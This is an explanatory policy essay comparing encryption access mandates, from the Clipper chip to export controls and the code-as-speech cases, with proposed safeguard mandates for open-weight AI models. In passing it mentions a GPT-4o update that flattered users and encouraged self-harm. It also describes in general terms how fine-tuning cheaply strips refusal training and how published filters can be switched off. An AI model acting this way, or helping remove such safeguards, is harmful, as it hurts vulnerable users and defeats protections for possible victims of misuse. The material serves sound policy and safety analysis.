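# What encryption access mandates teach about requiring safeguards in open-weight AI models

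## What the two kinds of mandate ask for

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Since the early 1990s, governments have tried to make companies keep a way for the police to read encrypted data. An access mandate is a legal duty to keep communications or stored data readable to authorities who have legal authorisation. A related argument has begun over AI. Some developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers a model learns in training, which lets anyone download the model, run it and change it. Some lawmakers and researchers want these developers to build in protections against misuse that keep working after publication. A safeguard mandate is a legal duty to build in such protections.

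Governments want access mandates because encryption can prevent investigators from reading evidence even when they have a valid warrant. The FBI's director and the British prime minister were both making this complaint when Abelson, Anderson and colleagues wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). The case for safeguard mandates rests on the fear that a capable model will help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and keeps their weights private, argued in July 2026 that open weights may raise that risk.

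The main structural difference is who is protected. Encryption protects its user, and an access mandate requires a way for someone else to get past that protection. A safeguard in an AI model protects other people from the user, so a safeguard mandate adds a restriction that the user may want to remove.

### Keys, and providers that do not hold them

An encryption key is a number that a program uses to scramble data or to unscramble it. A symmetric key does both. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a person's public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt the result. Abelson and colleagues, fifteen computer scientists and security experts, describe a common way to combine the two methods. The sender's software encrypts the message with a symmetric key, encrypts that key with the recipient's public key, and sends both. The recipient's device uses its private key to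 recover the symmetric key, then decrypts the message with it.

With this arrangement, anyone who steals the private key can read every message ever sent under it. Newer systems therefore use forward secrecy. The two devices agree on a new key for each exchange and delete it afterwards, and they use their long-term keys only to prove their identities. Someone who later steals the keys on a device can't use them to decrypt earlier messages.

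A court's access to encrypted messages depends on who holds the keys. If a company keeps them on its own servers, it can decrypt a customer's messages and hand them over. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys. The company relays messages it cannot read, so a warrant can compel it to produce the data it has, but not readable messages.

Signal (2026), the organisation behind the messaging app of that name, published a good example in March. A federal grand jury in Washington had asked only when the accounts for 37 phone numbers were created and when they last connected. Seven of the accounts did not exist, Signal had nothing for the relevant period on another 24, and it handed over data on the other six. An earlier subpoena, which Signal published in 2021, asked for users' correspondence, names and addresses, but Signal could produce only the same two kinds of timestamp.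 Signal is an extreme case, since by its own account it collects a fraction of the data that the average service does. A provider that cannot read messages may still hold contact lists and other records that investigators find useful.

Stored data raises the same problem. A phone encrypts its storage with a random key, then encrypts that key with a second one derived from the owner's passcode and, on some models, an identifier unique to the device. In the iPhone that Abelson and colleagues described in 2015, a tamper-resistant processor also limited passcode guesses to one every 80 milliseconds. A manufacturer that never learns the passcode cannot simply decrypt the phone's data for the police.

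*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) observes that encryption does all this for anyone who uses it, including criminals. The long fight over whether a technical compromise could give the authorities access is known as the Crypto Wars. The simplest access mandate requires the provider to keep the keys, which means giving up end-to-end encryption. Another form, key escrow, stores a copy of each decryption key with a third party for the authorities to use. In a common version, the sender's software encrypts the symmetric key twice, once for the recipient and once with an escrow agent's public key, and sends both copies with the message. Police who intercept the message can ask the agent to decrypt the second copy.

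Client-side scanning uses software on the user's own device to check content before encryption or after decryption. The software can report what it finds, and nobody else needs to be given the encryption keys. Governments have considered it mostly for scanning mandates, which legally require checking users' messages or files for prohibited content.

### Weights, and developers that have let them go

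A model's weights determine how it turns an input into an output. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has about 117 billion parameters in a file of 61 gibibytes. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, but the finished model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model without paying to train it.

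An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many of these models, though often called open source, are released without the training data or the full code. A hosted model instead runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface.

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection and acquires most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer shapes its responses, partly through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests the developer has ruled out. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. A model with this training will usually decline to give dangerous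 instructions, but it may still contain the knowledge needed to write them. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and it costs far less than the original training. It can make a model better at drafting contracts in Swahili, but it can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts an early demonstration on Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. Researchers undid its safety training for less than $200 of computing by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Another team did something similar with only about a hundred examples. Researchers have also removed protections from a hosted model through its provider's paid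 fine-tuning service, but a provider can monitor such a service and shut it down.

Hosted models have a second layer of protection outside the weights. Providers commonly filter inputs and outputs, check who their customers are and cut off accounts that break the rules. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that a developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, but a user can easily switch them off. Customer checks and monitoring disappear because the developer never sees the prompts. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

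The developer also cannot take the model back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face could take the file down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misuse, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies.

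Some proposed AI laws assume a kind of control that developers give up when they release a model's weights. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The provider of a hosted model could comply by turning off its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can't shut down a copy running on someone else's computer. It therefore has to build any protection it owes the public into the model before release.

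The largest open-weight models, however, take substantial hardware and skill to run and fine-tune. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that at the frontier the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors, but add that one such actor can pass a model stripped of its safeguards on to everybody else. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. People also want open weights in large part because they remove central control. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company, and outside researchers can study the model's internals and check what its developer says about it.

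### The two demands side by side

| | Access mandate | Safeguard mandate for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries the duty | Messaging services, device makers, network operators | The developer that publishes the model |
| What they must build | A way for the authorities to read content when the law allows | Protections against misuse that are hard to remove after release |
| Who holds the device or file | The user holds the device, but the provider often still runs the service and updates the software | The user holds the complete file and needs nothing more from the developer |
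| Whom the mechanism protects | Victims of crime, through the investigators who use it | Possible victims of an attack made with the model's help |
| Whom it restrains | The provider, which may not lock itself out; under key escrow and client-side scanning, also the user | The user |

A company that keeps its customers' keys can satisfy an access mandate on its own servers, so nothing on a customer's phone has to withstand tampering by the customer. Such cases provide a good deal of evidence about security and politics, but little about whether a safeguard can hold when a stranger controls the hardware it runs on.

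Key escrow and client-side scanning are closer parallels because each puts a mechanism on the user's own device that must keep working even if the user doesn't want it to. A sender could alter the software to omit the escrow agent's copy of the key or replace it with random digits. A phone owner with full control of the software could delete the scanner. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that much control from the start.

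Device makers can put a mechanism inside hardware that is difficult to open, as Apple does with the iPhone's tamper-resistant processor, which protects the owner against thieves. Model weights are an ordinary file with no chip around them, so any tamper resistance has to come from how the developer trained the model. Tamper resistance here means the effort it takes to remove the safeguards by changing the weights while keeping the model's abilities. The two cases are similar as engineering problems, but users have different things at stake. Someone whose keys are in escrow loses some privacy and security, while someone with a safeguarded model loses the use of certain capabilities.

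### Four measures

Cases as unlike as a telephone chip and a language model become comparable on four measures: technical feasibility, security cost, circumvention and political outcome.

A mandate is technically feasible if engineers can build what the law requires at the necessary scale, and if the result keeps working when the person holding it tries to disable it. Scale matters because a system that works within a company may not work for everyone. Many corporations already hold copies of the keys to their employees' devices, as Abelson and colleagues acknowledge, but in 1997 many of the same experts had found that key escrow for everyone was beyond the technology of the day. For open-weight models, the difficulty is mainly durability. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them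 laborious. A law that requires safeguards nobody can remove therefore demands much more than one that requires safeguards that are hard to remove.

Security cost is the harm that the mechanism does to people who have done nothing wrong. An escrow agent has to keep its private key for a long time, and anyone who steals the key can read every message that relied on it. This is why Abelson and colleagues judged all known forms of third-party escrow incompatible with forward secrecy. A safeguard in a model creates no master key to steal. The harm would instead fall on others, such as the security teams that, as Tse and colleagues describe, run open-weight models on their own machines to look for software flaws and respond to attacks. Knowledge of how to break into a system is hard to separate from knowledge of how to defend it, so a model that doesn't know how to attack systems may be little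 help in defending them.

People can also circumvent a mandate, which here means switching from the regulated product to another one; removing the mechanism from the regulated product counts as a failure of feasibility. How easily they can switch depends largely on foreign availability, meaning whether equivalent products exist outside the law's reach. Abelson and colleagues doubted that German and French organisations would use systems open to the US government when they could use local ones that were not. Most of the capable open-weight AI models are Chinese, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, who lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much capability a user gives up by choosing an open model over a closed one. AISI's *How Far Behind the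 Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that two Chinese models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A safeguard mandate that binds only American or European developers would not change those models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats the misuse of open weights as a shared international interest.

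Political outcome covers whether the demand became law, whether anyone enforced it, and who made it change or go away. It does not always match the other three measures. Abelson and colleagues believe that their 1997 findings helped to turn policymakers against escrow, but they attribute its abandonment in 2000 to pressure from industry during the dotcom boom and resistance from the European Union, among other causes. A bad design can survive if nobody powerful objects to it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency advised the government to build the capacity to monitor the models and to act as they grew more capable.

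## The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone else who had one. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published cipher that the US government had adopted, with 56-bit keys. Officials feared that criminals would use the boxes to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who worked in AT&T's research laboratories at the time, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials persuaded the company to replace DES with a new chip from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. AT&T recalled the DES boxes. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the chip, named Clipper, and AT&T announced a version of its box that contained it.

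The Clipper chip built key escrow into hardware. No law required anyone to buy a Clipper phone, so the scheme was never strictly an access mandate, but anyone who bought one had to accept the escrow. Its history therefore bears on whether such a mechanism can resist the device owner's attempts to bypass it, and whether people will accept it when they have a choice.

### How the chip worked

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a classified cipher that the NSA had designed. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, 24 more than those of DES, so there were about 16.8 million times as many possible keys. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, who managed the escrow programme, explains why the NSA kept the cipher secret. If it had published Skipjack, anyone could have written a program that used the strong cipher and left out the government's copy of the key. Manufacturers could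 therefore get Skipjack only inside a chip built to resist tampering and reverse engineering. The government invited several outside experts, including Denning, to examine the cipher, and they reported no significant risk of a hidden trapdoor.

Each chip had a serial number, a permanent unit key unique to that chip, and a permanent family key shared by all the chips. When the chip was new, a computer in a secure facility split its unit key into two components and gave one to each of two escrow agents. These were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal computing standards, and a division of the Treasury. The unit key was the exclusive-or of the components, meaning it had a 0 wherever their bits matched and a 1 wherever they differed. Someone who stole one component would learn nothing about the key. At first the agents kept the encrypted components on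 floppy disks in safes.

When two people secured a call, their boxes agreed on a new session key, and each chip sent the other a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, sets out its 128 bits:

| Part of the LEAF | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unit ID | 32 bits | Identifies the chip, and so the unit key that the police need |
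| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Allows the police to decrypt the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Allows the receiving chip to detect a false or damaged field |

The sending chip encrypted the whole field with the family key. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a LEAF that passed its check. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), which made the design a federal specification, also prohibited approved products from altering the LEAF or encrypting it a second time.

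Police who intercepted a call would run it through a special processor, which decrypted the LEAF with the family key and read the unit ID. They would send that ID to both agents and certify that they had legal authority for the wiretap. The processor would combine the agents' two components into the unit key, use it to decrypt the session key, and then decrypt the call. One phone's unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation, because both phones used the same session key. The police had to erase the unit key when their authorisation ended. Denning and Smid say the finished system was meant to take no more than two hours from the request to a decrypted call.

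### Blaze's attack

Blaze wanted to know what stopped someone from using Skipjack without sending a genuine LEAF. The NSA had given him a prototype card for personal computers containing Capstone, a more elaborate version of the Clipper chip, so he could write software to send data to the card and record its responses.

The receiving chip doesn't have the sender's unit key, so it cannot check whether the encrypted session key in a LEAF is real. It can check only the checksum. In Blaze's experiments, the card rejected a LEAF from an earlier session, because the checksum depended on the current session key. It also rejected a LEAF in which he had changed any single bit. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so 128 random bits have a one in 65,536 chance of decrypting to a field with the right checksum. The sender can test guesses privately on their own card.

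Each test took about 38 milliseconds on Blaze's equipment:

65,536 tries × 0.038 seconds = 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

This is an average, and about half of all searches would finish within 29 minutes, while roughly one in twenty would take more than two hours. Splitting the search across 60 cards brings the average below 45 seconds. Police who opened the resulting LEAF would see a valid checksum, but the unit ID and session key would be random digits.

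Blaze used the method in a file-encryption program that worked like an approved version except for a background delay. People might accept such a delay for email or fax, but not at the start of a telephone call. He also described easier tricks for two people who run altered software. For instance, the recipient's card can generate and load its own LEAF, so the sender never has to transmit one.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from June 1994, replied that its researchers had known and accepted that a determined user could disable the access feature. It added that anyone avoiding wiretaps would find it simpler to buy a device without escrow or to encrypt the call a second time. Denning and Smid point out that AT&T's phone offered no way to test guessed LEAFs and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly. They expected the production cards to pause or lock after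 too many false LEAFs. Blaze had considered such a lock and worried that an attacker could disable someone's card by injecting noise into the line.

A longer checksum would have been a better repair. At the speed Blaze measured, one card would need about five years to get past a 32-bit checksum. But the LEAF had no spare room, so the designers would have had to rework many components or shorten another field. The flaw was probably fixable, and it hardly affected the telephones for which the government had devised Clipper. Still, Blaze got around the escrow through the card's ordinary interface, without opening the tamper-resistant chip or breaking the NSA's secret cipher inside it.

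Someone who used Blaze's method kept the strong cipher and discarded only the part that gave the police access. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is much the same, because the user keeps the model's abilities and loses its refusals. Blaze expected that writing the altered software would take some expertise but installing it would take almost none, and that people would share patches over the Internet. One skilled person can likewise remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. This is easier than bypassing Clipper, though, because a Clipper user could not alter the chip at either end of the line and had to send something the receiving chip would accept. Someone running a model alone has no second device to get past and can change every weight, unless the developer has somehow locked the weights to particular hardware.

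### The argument for Clipper, and its sales

The police had good reason to worry about cheap encryption. American courts authorised 1,154 wiretaps in 1994, about three-quarters of them in drug investigations. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) explains that investigators had rarely met encryption because it was expensive and difficult to use. AT&T's box worked with any wired telephone and cost about $1,000. That was half the price of the secure phones that federal agencies were using, according to *Clipper Encryption* (1993), a briefing that FBI director William Sessions sent to the White House two months before the announcement.

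The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists three options that officials saw. The government could do nothing and risk losing the ability to wiretap. It could promote weak encryption, which would leave businesses and citizens exposed to spies and thieves. Or it could offer strong encryption with escrow, which would protect people against everyone except investigators with legal authority. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) stressed that escrow gave those investigators no new powers to listen.

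Some commenters on the proposed standard objected that criminals would not buy a phone that the government could tap. NIST replied that the administration wanted to make escrowed encryption widespread and affordable. The administration hoped that a good, cheap product would reduce demand for encryption without escrow, and that criminals would then end up with the same phones as everyone else. The argument is reasonable, since criminals often use whatever is convenient, but it works only if the escrowed product becomes the normal one.

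Critics suspected that the government would eventually ban alternatives to Clipper. In April 1993 the White House would not say that Americans were entitled to "an unbreakable commercial encryption product". By February 1994, NIST was telling commenters that the administration would not propose laws to limit encryption. A Congressional Research Service opinion later that year concluded that the government would need new legislation to impose Clipper beyond federal computer systems.

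NIST received comments from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, nearly all of whom opposed the standard. They objected to the secret cipher, doubted that the government could be an independent escrow agent, and complained that they had to judge the scheme before knowing who would hold the keys. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had collected 225 of the comments, so they reflect an organised campaign more than public opinion. A poll reported in Time (1994) is a better measure of public opinion. Two-thirds of the 1,000 Americans polled thought the privacy of phone calls more important than preserving police wiretaps. When interviewers told them about Clipper, 80% opposed it, though such answers depend a good deal on how the interviewer describes the chip.

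The administration still adopted the standard in February 1994, but few people bought the phones. By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 units of the TSD-3600 line, including a model without the Clipper chip. The Clipper-only model went mainly to the government. Sessions's briefing described a plan for the government to buy 9,000 units, so its own order may account for most of the total. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a note by Blaze, reports that most of the government's units stayed unopened in storage for more than ten years.

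NIST expected the escrow system to cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Divided among 15,000 phones, the running cost comes to more than $1,000 a year per phone, as much as the phone itself. The same escrow agents also held the keys for Fortezza, the production version of the card that Blaze had tested. Escrow could gain users where an employer chose the equipment. The NSA had sought bids for 750,000 Fortezza cards, largely for a Defense Department messaging system.

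Blaze later blamed Clipper's failure on economics as much as distrust. By the 1990s a computer could encrypt messages in software at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required a special chip. He thought escrow would have failed even if his attack had not worked.

### The 1996 report and the end of the scheme

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and technology, published its study of encryption policy in May 1996. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had security clearances, and those thirteen concluded that people could debate the policy properly without the classified details. Their conclusion mattered because the public had found it hard to answer officials whose evidence was secret.

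The committee accepted that the police and intelligence agencies had legitimate needs, but judged that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It also thought private use was inevitable in the long run because knowledge crosses borders easily. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, welcomed the study. CDT's *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996) emphasised the study's view that markets and users, not the needs of law enforcement, should drive the development of encryption. The National Research Council did recommend that the government explore escrow for its own uses, to learn how it might work, but did not promote it as the foundation of national policy.

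By then the administration had moved on to escrow in software and offered easier export to companies that adopted it. Blaze recounts that officials renamed the idea "key recovery" and revived it in several forms before giving up at the end of the decade. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998. NIST didn't withdraw the escrow standard until 2015, because it was obsolete.

### The case against any escrow

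The government could have fixed most of Clipper's particular faults by using a public cipher, a longer checksum and private escrow agents. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), written by eleven cryptographers and security experts including Blaze, therefore examined what any such scheme would have to do. It started from what the police wanted, which was rapid access to almost any encrypted communication without the user's knowledge. Most of the same people returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* in 2015, when escrow was again under discussion. Both reports raise the same three objections.

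One objection is complexity. A national scheme would have to connect thousands of products, escrow agents and police forces, and each connection could introduce a mistake. Each agent would also have to tell genuine requests from forged ones at any hour. The 2015 report adds that engineers find access features harder to test because the police use them covertly. Clipper supports this objection fairly well. It had only one cipher, one company programming the chips and two escrow agents, yet its designers still left a gap that one researcher found with a prototype card.

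A second objection is that escrow collects valuable keys in a few places. Sessions acknowledged in his own briefing that anyone who obtained the list of Clipper's chip keys could access the phones. *Keys Under Doormats* cited the then-recent theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which held sensitive files on federal employees, as an example of the harm that follows when many organisations depend on one insecure institution.

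The third is the loss of forward secrecy. AT&T's box set up a new session key for every call, which would normally have prevented a thief from decrypting recordings of past calls. The LEAF undid this protection by attaching a copy of the session key to the call, encrypted with a unit key that stayed the same for the life of the chip. An eavesdropper who recorded a phone's calls for years, and then obtained its unit key and the family key, could have decrypted them all.

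Supporters of escrow described ways to limit misuse of the keys. Denning and Smid described a system in which nobody needed to see a key, no single person or agency could obtain one alone, and detailed records would expose misuse. They considered the risk of unauthorised access negligible but did not formally assess it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed escrowing all but 40 bits of each key. The police, or a thief who stole the database, would then still have to search about a trillion possibilities for every key, which would discourage mass surveillance. This protection would weaken as computers got faster.

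Others noted that banks had for years bought systems that let them recover encrypted files, which showed that escrow was workable in some settings. But the 1997 report argued that companies want to recover stored data when an employee loses a key or leaves. They have little use for the key to a finished phone call, and they don't need recovery to be secret or to work across the whole country.

The National Research Council made probably the best argument for escrow, that its effect on security depends on what it is compared with. In 1996 most calls and files were unencrypted, so widespread escrowed encryption would have made them safer, though not as safe as ordinary strong encryption would have. Comparing escrow with no encryption was fair when Clipper appeared, but it was much less relevant by 2015, when many people already had strong encryption that escrow would have weakened.

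Police wiretaps still worked in the decade after the government gave up on the Clipper chip. Blaze cites official figures for 2010 showing that investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and that it never prevented them from recovering the evidence. They could often get the unencrypted text or the keys from a computer at one end of the conversation. These figures are weaker evidence about later years because they cover only wiretaps that investigators carried out and predate the widespread use of end-to-end encrypted messaging.

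## Export controls on encryption, 1991 to 2000

The US government could not make anyone buy a Clipper phone, but it could restrict what Americans exported. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the State Department kept a list of munitions that nobody could export without its permission, and the list included nearly all encryption, along with tanks and warplanes. According to the Congressional Research Service's January 2001 report *Encryption Export Controls*, exporters had little room to object because courts could not review the decision to call a product a munition, and officials did not have to consider whether foreigners could already buy something equivalent.

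Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States. But disclosing encryption software or technical data to a foreigner counted as an export even if it happened on American soil, so a cryptographer who discussed new work at a Chicago conference with foreign attendees could in theory need a licence.

### Forty bits

The State Department generally let companies export commercial encryption with 40-bit keys. An attacker can in principle break any such cipher by trying every key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. Suppose the attacker can test a billion a second:

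| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits (DES) | about 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.1 × 10^22 years |

On average, the key turns up about halfway through the search. Trying a billion keys a second took a lot of computing power in the 1990s, but a computer a thousandth as fast could still try every 40-bit key in 13 days. Trying every 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe, even on a machine a million times faster.

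Netscape and Microsoft therefore offered two versions of their browsers, one with 128-bit encryption for Americans and one with 40-bit encryption for most people abroad. Foreign companies made money by selling stronger encryption to users of the 40-bit version. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) describes a program from Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, that encrypted a 40-bit browser's traffic with 128-bit keys. Brokat, a German company, sold banks stronger encryption than the American browsers offered them. By 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking, although encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue.

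Software companies complained that it was impractical to develop separate products for home and abroad. A company that made only the weak version would be selling weak encryption to Americans too. Even a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA acknowledged that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary software. Browsers with either weak or strong encryption might visit a web server, so server software commonly supported both.

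### PGP and the printed book

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a Colorado programmer with no foreign sales to protect, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. He included its source code, the readable text that programmers write. Friends put PGP online, and people outside the United States soon had copies. Programmers in several countries worked on the next version, which came out in 1992 and used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys.

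In 1993 federal investigators began a criminal inquiry into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed it in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it.

By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally send abroad. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000) explains that, at the end of the decade, the regulations did not cover printed encryption code but did cover the same code in electronic form, even if it was free and anyone could download it. Other free software was exempt. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the code of PGP 5, which ran to more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and released a working international edition. The export rules had only added a good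 deal of tedious work for them.

The State Department let Phil Karn, an engineer, export a book containing encryption code but not a diskette with the same code. Karn challenged the distinction in court, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government. The government had argued that code on a disk would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to encrypt their messages. Karn objected that the ciphers were already available abroad or weak enough for the NSA to break. The judge considered this a foreign policy dispute and refused to decide it.

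### Bernstein and Junger

Two other plaintiffs did better. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had devised an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him publish the source code or his paper about it. He argued that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution almost never allows.

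A federal district court agreed, and in May 1999 so did a Ninth Circuit appeals panel, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the majority called "little better than no constraint at all". It held that a lawful licensing scheme must restrain speech only for a fixed period, give the speaker quick access to a court, and make the government prove its case there. The dissenting judge answered that most people use encryption code to protect their messages, and hardly anyone uses it to express anything.

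In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case with more judges. Before the court could rule, the government relaxed the export rules, and in February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code. Alan Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the opinion has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

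Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he needed an export licence for the programs but not for a textbook chapter containing code. He lost in the district court, which considered source code "inherently functional". In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional. National security might still justify them, but the government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rules would reduce them "in a direct and material way".

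These cases established that code can be speech, at least when people write it to be read. They did not settle whether the government could restrict encryption exports, and the Ninth Circuit panel expressly excluded object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, from its ruling. Courts can also restrict code that counts as protected speech, as in 2001, when another appeals court held that the First Amendment covered a program for decoding DVDs but still upheld an order against distributing it.

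### Are model weights speech?

In 2024, a group led by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla told the government that export controls on publishing model weights might violate the First Amendment, relying on the encryption cases. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was responding to that group.

In his view, the cases support a much narrower principle than "code is speech". A court should ask whether people use a particular piece of code mainly to communicate or mainly to make a machine do something. Programmers read one another's source code, but not even a skilled engineer can read a list of billions of weights and understand it. (Printed in hexadecimal at 3,000 characters a page, the 61-gibibyte file of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would fill about 44 million pages.) He also borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*, that a padlock is not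 speech even though handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works.

Scientific data can be as unreadable as model weights, and courts might well protect it. Rozenshtein replies that people use data to describe the world but mostly use weights to run a model. He concedes that a ban on distributing weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody can read its object code. He thinks this rarely matters, because most people use hosted models. His argument seems less convincing for users who need a private copy, such as hospitals.

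Others argue for protection without claiming that anyone reads the weights. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) maintained that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both publishing and using open models. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues for the hardest test for a law to pass, starting from *Moody v. NetChoice*. In that 2024 case, the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to show users as editorial judgment. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, draws on the same case to argue that a company also makes expressive choices when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and designs its guardrails. He adds that Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source.

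Barthold's argument is more relevant to safeguard mandates than the old encryption cases are. An export rule controls who may receive a model, but a safeguard mandate could require the developer to remove virology papers from the training data or train the model to refuse certain questions. If these are editorial choices, the government would be overriding them directly. But a rule against helping someone build a weapon looks more like a rule about a dangerous product than one about opinions, and choosing training data is fairly different from choosing what to print in a newspaper.

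Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but still recommends that any licensing system for weights include protections for speech. The three conditions in *Bernstein* would be a sensible start. If courts applied the standard in *Junger*, the government would also need evidence that its rule worked. A developer could point out that users can strip the safeguards cheaply or download an equivalent model from abroad, and a court might have to take this argument more seriously than the judge in Karn's case did.

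### Counting foreign products

Opponents of the encryption controls made a similar argument and tried to support it by counting encryption products made outside the United States. Hoffman and colleagues, most of them at George Washington University, started with a database that a security company had kept from 1993 to 1997, then posted requests to newsgroups and mailing lists and searched the web. By May 1999 they had found 805 products from 35 countries, including 139 from Britain and 104 from Germany. The count in December 1997 had been 656 products from 29 countries.

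At least 167 of the 805 products used a cipher stronger than DES. The researchers had bought or downloaded some foreign products over the years and judged them about as good as American ones on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that opposed the controls, partly funded the study, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which then owned PGP. The coalition and these two employees had an interest in a large count, though that doesn't make the count wrong.

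*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise when access mandates were again under discussion. Schneier asked the readers of his blog and newsletter, who numbered over 250,000, to send in products, and they submitted about 600. The team found more in Wikipedia lists, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. The final list had 865 products from 55 countries, with 304 from the United States and 546 from abroad. The largest foreign sources were Germany with 112, Britain with 54 and Canada with 47. About 44% of the foreign products were free.

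They also found that some projects could easily move to another country. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, other people continued it in at least three versions, based in France, Germany and Tanzania. Silent Circle, a company that sold secure communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland the same year.

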